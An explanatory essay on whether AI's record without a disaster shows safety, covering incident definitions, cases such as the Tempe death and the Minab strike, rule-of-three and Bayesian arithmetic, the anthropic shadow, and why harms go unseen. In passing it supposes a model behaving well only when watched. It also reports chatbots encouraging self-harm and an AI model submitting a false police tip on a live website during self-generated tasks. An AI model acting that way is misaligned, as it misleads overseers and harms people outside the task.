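# Is the absence of an AI disaster a sign of safety? Early warnings, near misses and the cost of waiting

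## What counts as an AI incident, and what has happened so far?

The safety record of artificial intelligence (AI) plays a large part in the debate over how strictly governments should regulate it. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems every week, and no known AI accident matches the scale of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands. Some people conclude that the danger is small, or at least that strong rules can wait until a disaster shows what they should cover. Others argue that such a disaster may come too late to learn from, and that governments should act on weaker evidence.

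Much of the argument depends on three terms, which old gas heaters in a block of rented flats can illustrate. A heater that burns badly gives off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. If a tenant breathes it and falls ill, that is an *incident*, an event in which a technology contributed to actual harm. If the gas builds up overnight but the tenant happens to have left a window open, that is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard. A *warning sign* is any evidence of possible harm that comes before proof. Examples include the near miss itself, soot on the heater's casing, a high reading at an inspection, and the basic chemistry of gas that burns with too little air.

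Now suppose one tenant spends a night in hospital and recovers. The scare might lead the landlord to replace every heater before somebody dies. The tenant's illness is a *warning shot*, a limited but alarming event that might persuade those in charge to act before something worse happens. If the landlord removes the heaters because a detector kept sounding, and the only fault was the detector's dying battery, she has responded to a *false alarm*, a warning that led to action against a risk that turned out to be absent or minor. If instead a tenant reports soot, she does nothing, and a family dies that winter, the report was a *missed warning*, one that was correct but that nobody acted on in time. The landlord has to decide whether to act before she knows how serious the risk is.

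### Three definitions of an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses as well as harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, does not count near misses as AI incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". An incident that causes a death is "serious". The most severe category is the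 "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope.

That top category has no minimum number of deaths. It may also include widespread, long-lasting effects, so a slow harm across a whole society could qualify without any single disastrous event. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the definitions took more than 18 months of deliberation and let each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address.

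The AI Incident Database, a public archive of news and official reports, has a lower threshold. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important role. The editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. They judge the AI system's role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. It usually does not count if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

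Editors also normally leave out errors that stay inside testing. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in an OpenAI test but reached another company's real computers. Much of the evidence about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from tests, so a count of incidents omits many warning signs. But it includes modest harms, such as a court filing with AI errors that a lawyer later corrects.

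The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", which providers of high-risk AI systems must report to the authorities under *Article 73*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what the term covers: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses are excluded, so a regulator with no other source of information would never hear about them. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report anything else. The European Commission gives early detection of risks as one aim of the duty, which is odd, since the duty begins only once harm has happened.

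### Deaths with a clear cause, and deaths without one

AI's physical role in causing harm is clearest in the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck her at about 39 miles per hour as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing.

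The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but the engineers had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at her phone.

The car killed Herzberg, but the board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. So the official finding put a human failure first even though it was clear how Herzberg died. A government that waits for a disaster in which AI alone is to blame may wait a long time, because a person nearly always plays some part.

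AI's role is much more open to dispute in suicides that follow long chatbot use. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. They allege that months of conversation with the chatbot encouraged their son to end his life. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that ChatGPT directed him towards help more than a hundred times. Even if both descriptions of the transcripts are accurate, they don't settle whether he would have lived without the chatbot. That question is even harder to answer across millions of users, some of whom would be at risk anyway.

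The number of lawsuits gives only a rough idea of the scale. By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). But a suit is an allegation, and 30 of these were new suits about a single event, the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether one model harming many people separately counts as one incident or many.

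### Has AI caused a mass-casualty event?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is one possible AI incident. The shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to a Mother Jones investigation that Dupré (2026) describes in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*. But a person planned and carried out the killing, and the lawsuits are about whether the conversations made it more likely or more deadly.

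The missile strike on an elementary school in the town of Minab is the more difficult case. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

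It is still unclear how much that recommendation mattered, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Erfan (2026) names only AI as a cause in the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the article, a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists overreliance on AI as one contributing factor alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) cites leaks that point to human negligence: the school had once been a navy building, and officials ignored warnings. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision.

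These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. A system can recommend a target and a person can approve it without a proper check, and it may take both to cause the deaths. AI can also play a part without malfunctioning. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

A broad enough definition of AI would make the date even earlier. The AI Incident Database lists the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automated flight-control system acted on faulty sensor data and forced the planes' noses down, killing 346 people. That system followed fixed rules that engineers had written, so it would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of an "AI system", which covers only machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs.

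By December 2026, no published investigation or court ruling had found AI to be the main cause of a mass-casualty event. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, set its threshold for critical harm at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. More than 100 people died at Minab, but there is no agreement on the cause.

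A near miss with far larger stakes may have occurred the same year. In the spring, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes a CNN source as saying that the error "almost started a war". In an op-ed quoted by Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender write that the intelligence report described the ship as carrying nuclear-weapons components, and that officials looked into it only moments before the operation. They note that no other major outlet had verified CNN's story, so it deserves some caution.

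The three definitions sort these events quite differently:

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test car kills a pedestrian, Tempe | Serious AI incident | Incident | Fits "serious incident", but predates the Act and happened outside the EU |
| Suicides after long chatbot use | Serious AI incident if the chatbot contributed | Incident, even while only alleged | Fits "serious incident" if the chatbot contributed |
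| School strike, Minab | Serious AI incident if Maven contributed; arguably an AI disaster | Incident, even while only alleged | Outside the Act, which exempts military systems |
| Chinese ship, if the report is accurate | AI hazard | Incident (near harm) | Outside the Act |

Someone who says that AI has not yet caused a disaster may therefore mean that no AI system has killed many people by itself, which is true on the public evidence. It is harder to be confident that there has been no disaster under the OECD's wording, which requires only that the use of AI led "directly or indirectly" to the harm and that a community's ability to cope was in doubt. A town that lost at least 123 children in a morning almost certainly meets the second condition.

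### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the choice between acting early and acting late in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, long before modern AI. The problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects, which appear only with wide use. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a government could easily have restricted cars but had no good reason to. By 1970 the smog and road deaths were obvious, but whole cities depended on driving. The point at which changing course becomes very difficult or impossible is called *lock-in*.

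Collingridge favoured small steps, flexible designs and decisions spread among many people, so that society could learn quickly from mistakes that did little damage. He did not conclude that governments should block a technology until its makers prove it harmless. His advice is sensible where mistakes stay small and come to light in time. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether its mistakes will do both.

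*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

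This differs from Collingridge's version in two ways. First, he worried mainly that the technology would become fixed, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a poor rule can become fixed too, so the fear of lock-in is a reason for caution about both the technology and the rules. Second, AI changes quickly. Time normally eases Collingridge's first problem because people learn about a technology by living with it, but researchers may finish studying one generation of AI models after most users have moved to the next. AI has also spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026.

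Bengio and colleagues also separate risks that have already caused documented harm, such as AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images, from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. Systematic data on how common these scams and images are is still scarce, but a government can study known cases and adjust its rules as it learns more. For the uncertain, severe risks, there may be no such cases, and the first proof of a risk could be the event the rules were meant to prevent.

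## What does a record without a disaster tell us about the risk?

Statisticians can estimate how large a risk might be even when nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a hospital starts sending low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards, which have no heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has come to harm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, uses this example to show how little 100 good outcomes can rule out.

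### The rule of three

Call the unknown chance of harm to each patient p. The chance that one patient comes to no harm is 1 − p. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the chance that n patients in a row come to no harm is (1 − p)^n. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set the chance of a clean record at 5%:

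(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a harm has not occurred in n occasions on which it could have, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n, with what statisticians call 95% confidence. If none of 100 patients is harmed, for example, the upper limit is 3%. The number of occasions, n, is the *exposure*, and the approximation works when it is about 30 or more.

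The 3% is an upper limit, and the real figure may be far lower. If the true risk were 3%, the hospital would have had about a one-in-20 chance of seeing no harm, so a risk that high is unlikely but possible. When a hospital needs a single estimate, Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n), which comes to 0.4% here. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever they read of an operation with no complications.

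When the record is very short, the upper limit on the risk is so high that it is almost useless. If the unit is a year and a technology has had three years without a disaster, the exact equation gives an upper limit of 63% a year. Hardly anyone believes that the yearly risk of an AI disaster is that high, but they must have reasons other than three years without one.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

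That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, researchers would have to count about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. It would take even longer if the cars were safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

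When RAND published the study, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now runs taxis in five US metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. That difference is much too large to be due to chance.

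Waymo's mileage is now almost exactly RAND's 275 million, but that is not enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. Waymo also considers its mileage still too small to compare deaths alone in a meaningful way.

A death could also count against Waymo's record without revealing much about its software, because Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault. On 16 November 2026, a car hit a Waymo taxi stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo taxi. Three people went to hospital, and the one in critical condition was reportedly the driver who hit the taxi, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

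Waymo's good record on injuries has limits too. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the taxis drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. It also pools miles driven by many versions of the software, because each version has too few to judge separately.

### How much should three quiet years change anyone's mind?

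The rule of three gives a ceiling on the risk, but not the probability that a technology is dangerous, which is what most people want to know. To find that probability, a person has to start with an estimate and revise it using Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Take two hypotheses about a technology. Under the first, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. Under the second, the chance is 0.1%. Someone with no idea which is right might give each a probability of 50%. Three years then pass without a disaster. The first hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%, and the second gave it 0.999³, or about 99.7%. The new probability of the first hypothesis is:

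(0.5 × 0.729) / (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.997) ≈ 0.42

So three years without a disaster lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis only from 50% to about 42%. The chance of a disaster in the following year, averaged over the two hypotheses, falls from about 5% to 4.3%.

That assumes people would recognise every disaster. Suppose instead that half of all disasters would go unrecognised, perhaps because the harm is spread thinly or its cause is in dispute. The yearly chance of a *recognised* disaster is then 5% under the first hypothesis and 0.05% under the second. Three quiet years now lower the first hypothesis only to about 46%. The gap widens with time:

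| Years with no recognised disaster | Dangerous hypothesis, if people recognise every disaster | If they recognise half | If they recognise none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% | 50% |
| 30 | 4% | 18% | 50% |

A lack of warnings is evidence of safety only to the extent that danger would have produced warnings. If the landlord's carbon monoxide detector has stayed quiet all winter, that is evidence that the heaters are safe, but only if the detector was working and its battery hadn't been flat since October.

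The starting figure of 50% is arbitrary, and over such a short period it affects the result much more than the record does. If a pessimist starts at 90% and an optimist at 10%, updating correctly on three quiet years moves them to 87% and about 8%, so they disagree almost as much as before.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that when an event has not yet happened, estimates of its risk can depend heavily on starting assumptions. After ten trials without the event, assumptions that statisticians often treat as neutral can put the upper limit anywhere from almost zero to 24%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should use whatever else they know. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts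 the upper limit at 1.8%. But doctors know that the old agent causes such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and if they expect the new one to be roughly similar, the upper limit drops to 0.11%.

Frontier AI has no older equivalent with a known rate of disasters, so any starting estimate of the risk has to come from evidence such as test results, near misses and theories of how the systems work. People who interpret that evidence differently will keep disagreeing about the danger, no matter how carefully they count the years without a disaster.

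### Why the calculations fail for AI

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and that each carries the same risk, but neither assumption fits AI well.

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may not have the same risks as the old one. In another of Quigley and colleagues' hospital examples, two serious complications occurred in about 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then required a radiologist to check each tube's position on an X-ray, and the next 125 insertions passed without a serious complication. But the count had to start again with the new procedure, and for 125 cases the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, six times the old rate. The hospital could not yet use that rule to show that the change had helped. An AI company that releases a new model has the same problem, unless it has good reason to think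 that the new model will behave like the old one.

Copies of one model can also fail together, because they share the same flaws, and millions of people may be using them at once. Suppose a landlord owns 1,000 identical heaters with a valve that sticks below −15°C. If she treats a mild winter with no accidents as 1,000 trials, the rule of three gives a risk of at most 0.3% per heater each winter. But none of those trials tested the valve below −15°C, and all 1,000 heaters fail on the first night that cold.

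Something similar could happen with AI as people give it new work. A chatbot that only answers questions has few ways to do great damage, but the same model might have many if a company lets it move money or run machinery. Years of harmless conversation would be poor evidence of how it handles either task. A model might also behave well only when it detects that people are watching, in which case its good record would be a poor guide to how it behaves unsupervised.

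The largest problem is that the worst outcomes may be rare and enormous. A technology might kill ten people a year in ordinary accidents and also have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that kills ten million. The disaster risk averages 10,000 deaths a year, a thousand times as many as the ordinary accidents, yet there is a 99% chance that no such disaster happens in the first ten years. Anyone who judges the technology by its first decade will probably count about 100 deaths and miss nearly all of the risk. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance of that size.

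Because of these problems, a large number of uneventful conversations, or a few uneventful years, can be much weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic suggests. The problems do not always make AI more dangerous than its record suggests, however. A new model may be safer than the last one, and because all copies of a model share a design, one repair can fix them all.

### The anthropic shadow

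A few kinds of disaster would leave nobody alive to record them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that Earth's long survival can therefore give "a false sense of security". Even if some cosmic event typically wiped out all life in a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to study the past would find that their own planet had escaped.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named this blind spot in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They claim that people who estimate a risk from past events will underestimate it if such events could have prevented those people from existing. Their simplest model involves a huge volcanic eruption. Ćirković had already published it, with the same numbers, in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

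Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given period (P = 0.5), and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one (Q = 0.1). About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The formula for this share is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the share that survivors find. This factor grows as eruptions become deadlier, and if nobody could survive one, no survivor would find a trace of one.

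Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Survivors should expect to find 9% if they already know that the true chance is 50%. Real survivors do not know the true chance, because they are trying to estimate it. Their survival is evidence about it, since people are more likely to survive where eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels out the bias. Given a long enough record, survivors can estimate the risk of an eruption from how often eruptions have happened, just as they could estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses.

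Thomas illustrates the point with an imagined Martian, safe on her own planet, who studies Earth's history. She and a person on Earth know the same things about Earth's past eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have discovered that humanity had died out.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player who pulls the trigger and survives almost certainly has the safer gun. Someone who thinks survival proves nothing, because the dead cannot observe anything, should be just as willing to switch guns for a second round as to keep the same one. A player who plans to switch has about a one-in-1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for one who keeps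 the same gun.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. If humanity had a 1% chance of surviving it under a high-risk hypothesis and a 90% chance under a low-risk one, its survival favours the low-risk hypothesis by 90 to 1.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* concedes that the shadow still arises if there are many inhabited planets and people reason as though they were picked at random from only those observers living at the same stage of their planet's history. But "the same stage" is hard to define outside a simple model, and it is hard to justify choosing that group. A commenter on the post defended the shadow by arguing that people must treat their own survival as given, but later withdrew the argument. On balance, the shadow's critics have the better case.

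The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because the anthropic shadow could hide only a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. An AI disaster on the scale of Bhopal would leave many witnesses, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence about the risk. Ćirković and colleagues also wrote mainly about natural hazards, and noted that deep history generally reveals little about human-made ones.

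The AI record is also very short. Suppose that "disaster" in the earlier calculation means human extinction. Three years of survival should then provide little reassurance, because they lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis only from 50% to 42% if Thomas is right, and not at all if survival is not evidence of safety.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

A clean record is strong evidence when exposure is high, the system and its surroundings stay much the same, and failures are easy to see. Waymo's record on serious injuries is nearly clean and comes close to meeting all three conditions. In the areas where its taxis drive, human drivers have a crash that causes a serious injury about once every five million miles, so Waymo's 271 million miles are plenty for a comparison. The taxis' sensors detect collisions, and Waymo must tell the federal road-safety regulator about crashes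 that involve an injury. Its software keeps changing, but driving on city streets changes much less.

Some claims about chatbots pass the same test. If a week of ordinary use had a one-in-a-million chance of killing the user immediately and obviously, about 700 of AI's 700 million weekly users would die each week, and the cause would soon be clear. That has not happened, so we can safely conclude that the risk of such a death is far lower.

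The number of users is much less reassuring about suicides that follow months of conversation with a chatbot. The exposure is just as high, but the failures are hard to see because the chatbot's part in any one death is easy to dispute.

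## Why is harm from AI hard to see early?

The first symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning are a headache and nausea, which feel like flu. A tenant with a faulty heater may not realise that anything is seriously wrong, or she may blame a virus. Even if she blames the heater, she may mention it only to a neighbour. The landlord could then truthfully say that nobody has ever reported a poisoning.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from an AI harm to a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and make a record of it that survives. Someone then has to report it, and the report has to reach a database whose definition of an incident it fits. The losses compound, so if half the harms that reached each of the first three filters got through, only one in eight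 would get through all three.

Some harms from AI are easy to notice. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. The mistake was sudden and strange, and it clearly began with the detector. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its collection of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children.

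Mengesha and colleagues contrast such events with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one rejection, so nobody notices the pattern, and eventually the lender replaces the model. Many harms fall somewhere between these two:

| Harm | Do people notice it? | Do they link it to AI? | Does a record survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
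| Driverless car hits a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the car's data and police files |
| Weapons detector mistakes crisps for a gun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suicide after months of chatbot use | Yes | Sometimes, and often in dispute | Of the death, but not always of the conversations |
| Credit model marks down certain postcodes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

### Rare injuries and common ones

Suppose two drugs each injure 50 out of every 100,000 people who take them. The first causes an injury that only one person in that group would otherwise have had, so doctors see 51 cases where they expected one. The second causes heart attacks, which 1,000 of those people would have had anyway. Doctors see 1,050 heart attacks, but chance alone often moves the total by about 30 in either direction, so only the first drug is likely to alarm anyone.

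The West German company Chemie Grünenthal put the sedative thalidomide on general sale in October 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It could stop a baby's limbs from developing, so that the hands or feet grew almost directly from the trunk. Without the drug, this defect affects fewer than one baby in 100,000.

The Australian obstetrician William McBride became suspicious in 1961, after three babies with severe malformations were born at his hospital within a few weeks. That December he wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, while about 1.5% of all babies had an abnormality of any kind. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz had reached the same conclusion in Hamburg and warned the manufacturer, Grünenthal, in mid-November. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany by the end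 of that month. By then it had harmed thousands of babies, and the worldwide total was more than 10,000.

The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which were already common. Merck began selling it in the United States in May 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in November 2000, 0.4% of those who took Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those who took an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial could not rule that out, because none of its patients took a placebo.

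A later trial of about 2,600 patients did include a placebo group. By September 2004, 46 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or other problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx that month, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, a safety officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

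Thalidomide was on sale for almost as many years as Vioxx, but it took far fewer cases to raise the alarm. One doctor suspected thalidomide after three babies were born with malformations. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to suspect a painkiller, so it took trials with thousands of people to reveal the increase in heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx.

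If chatbots contribute to suicides, the extra deaths will be hard to distinguish from those that would have happened anyway, as was the case with heart attacks caused by Vioxx. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, and the yearly total rose by roughly 2,200 between 2020 and 2021 alone. Chatbots could cause or prevent several hundred deaths a year without visibly changing the national figures. Merck, which made Vioxx, had trials with comparison groups, but AI companies do not have to run such a trial before they release a general-purpose chatbot.

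### Attribution and records

People who know they have been harmed may still not know that AI was involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. An editor can see the traffic fall but may find it hard to prove which change was responsible. A reader who never comes across an article does not know that anything is missing.

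When someone dies by suicide after using a chatbot, the death is obvious, but the chatbot's part in it is open to dispute. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after several months in an increasingly close relationship with a chatbot character. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if each reply would pass a safety check on its own.

Records of harm are often scattered. The company that makes a model may see the conversations while a hospital sees the injury, and neither knows what the other has. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no one organisation can see every sign of harm, and that detecting a thinly spread harm may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Published accounts can also contain too little detail to be useful. In 112 of their 1,331 cases, Jiao and colleagues could not tell from the reports what kind of harm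 the child had suffered.

Companies add little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which they must warn investors of important risks. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news.

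This does not show that the companies broke the rules. The filings are for investors, and a harm to Turkish newspapers may cost Google nothing. But the filings are among the few public documents in which companies must describe the risks of their AI. New laws require some developers to report serious incidents to regulators, though usually not to the public.

### How often do chatbots respond badly to talk of self-harm?

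Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure one harm that the filters mostly hide. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and compared how often a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers first searched databases of news reports. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses software to gather and sort articles, returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were repeats of one story or general articles about chatbots and mental health. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

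They then estimated the number of conversations from OpenAI's own figures:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% of them were in the United States. Adjusting for ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots gave a total of 34 million weekly US users across all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
2. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot, that gave 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
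3. OpenAI also published test results for successive models. From these the researchers estimated that ChatGPT gave an undesirable response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, and 8% of the time from October.

The two methods gave these results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
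| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations that went badly | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure rose by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper prints the fraction upside down, but the 0.55 is right. Chatbots apparently became safer to confide in, but the number of bad responses still rose because many more people were confiding in them.

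The monitor counts events in which somebody died or was hurt, while the estimate of 4 million counts conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, most of which may have led to no injury. So the monitor did not miss 4 million injuries. But nobody could have learned from four news stories how often chatbots respond badly, or that the chatbots were improving.

The estimate is also rough. It assumes that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT and that all chatbots respond equally well, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. Chatbots that play characters, which are especially popular with teenagers, may well respond worse. But the 60% figure based on OpenAI's tests is probably too high for ordinary conversations, because the tests used deliberately challenging ones. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, the researchers' model gave a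 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

### Delays and blind spots inside companies

AI companies keep detailed logs of what their models do, which should make problems easier to find, but only if someone reads them. On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a real case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

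Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months later, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. They found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. It did no known harm. The police had held a record of the tip since July but had no reason to connect it with an AI model, while Anthropic could have made the connection but hadn't noticed the incident.

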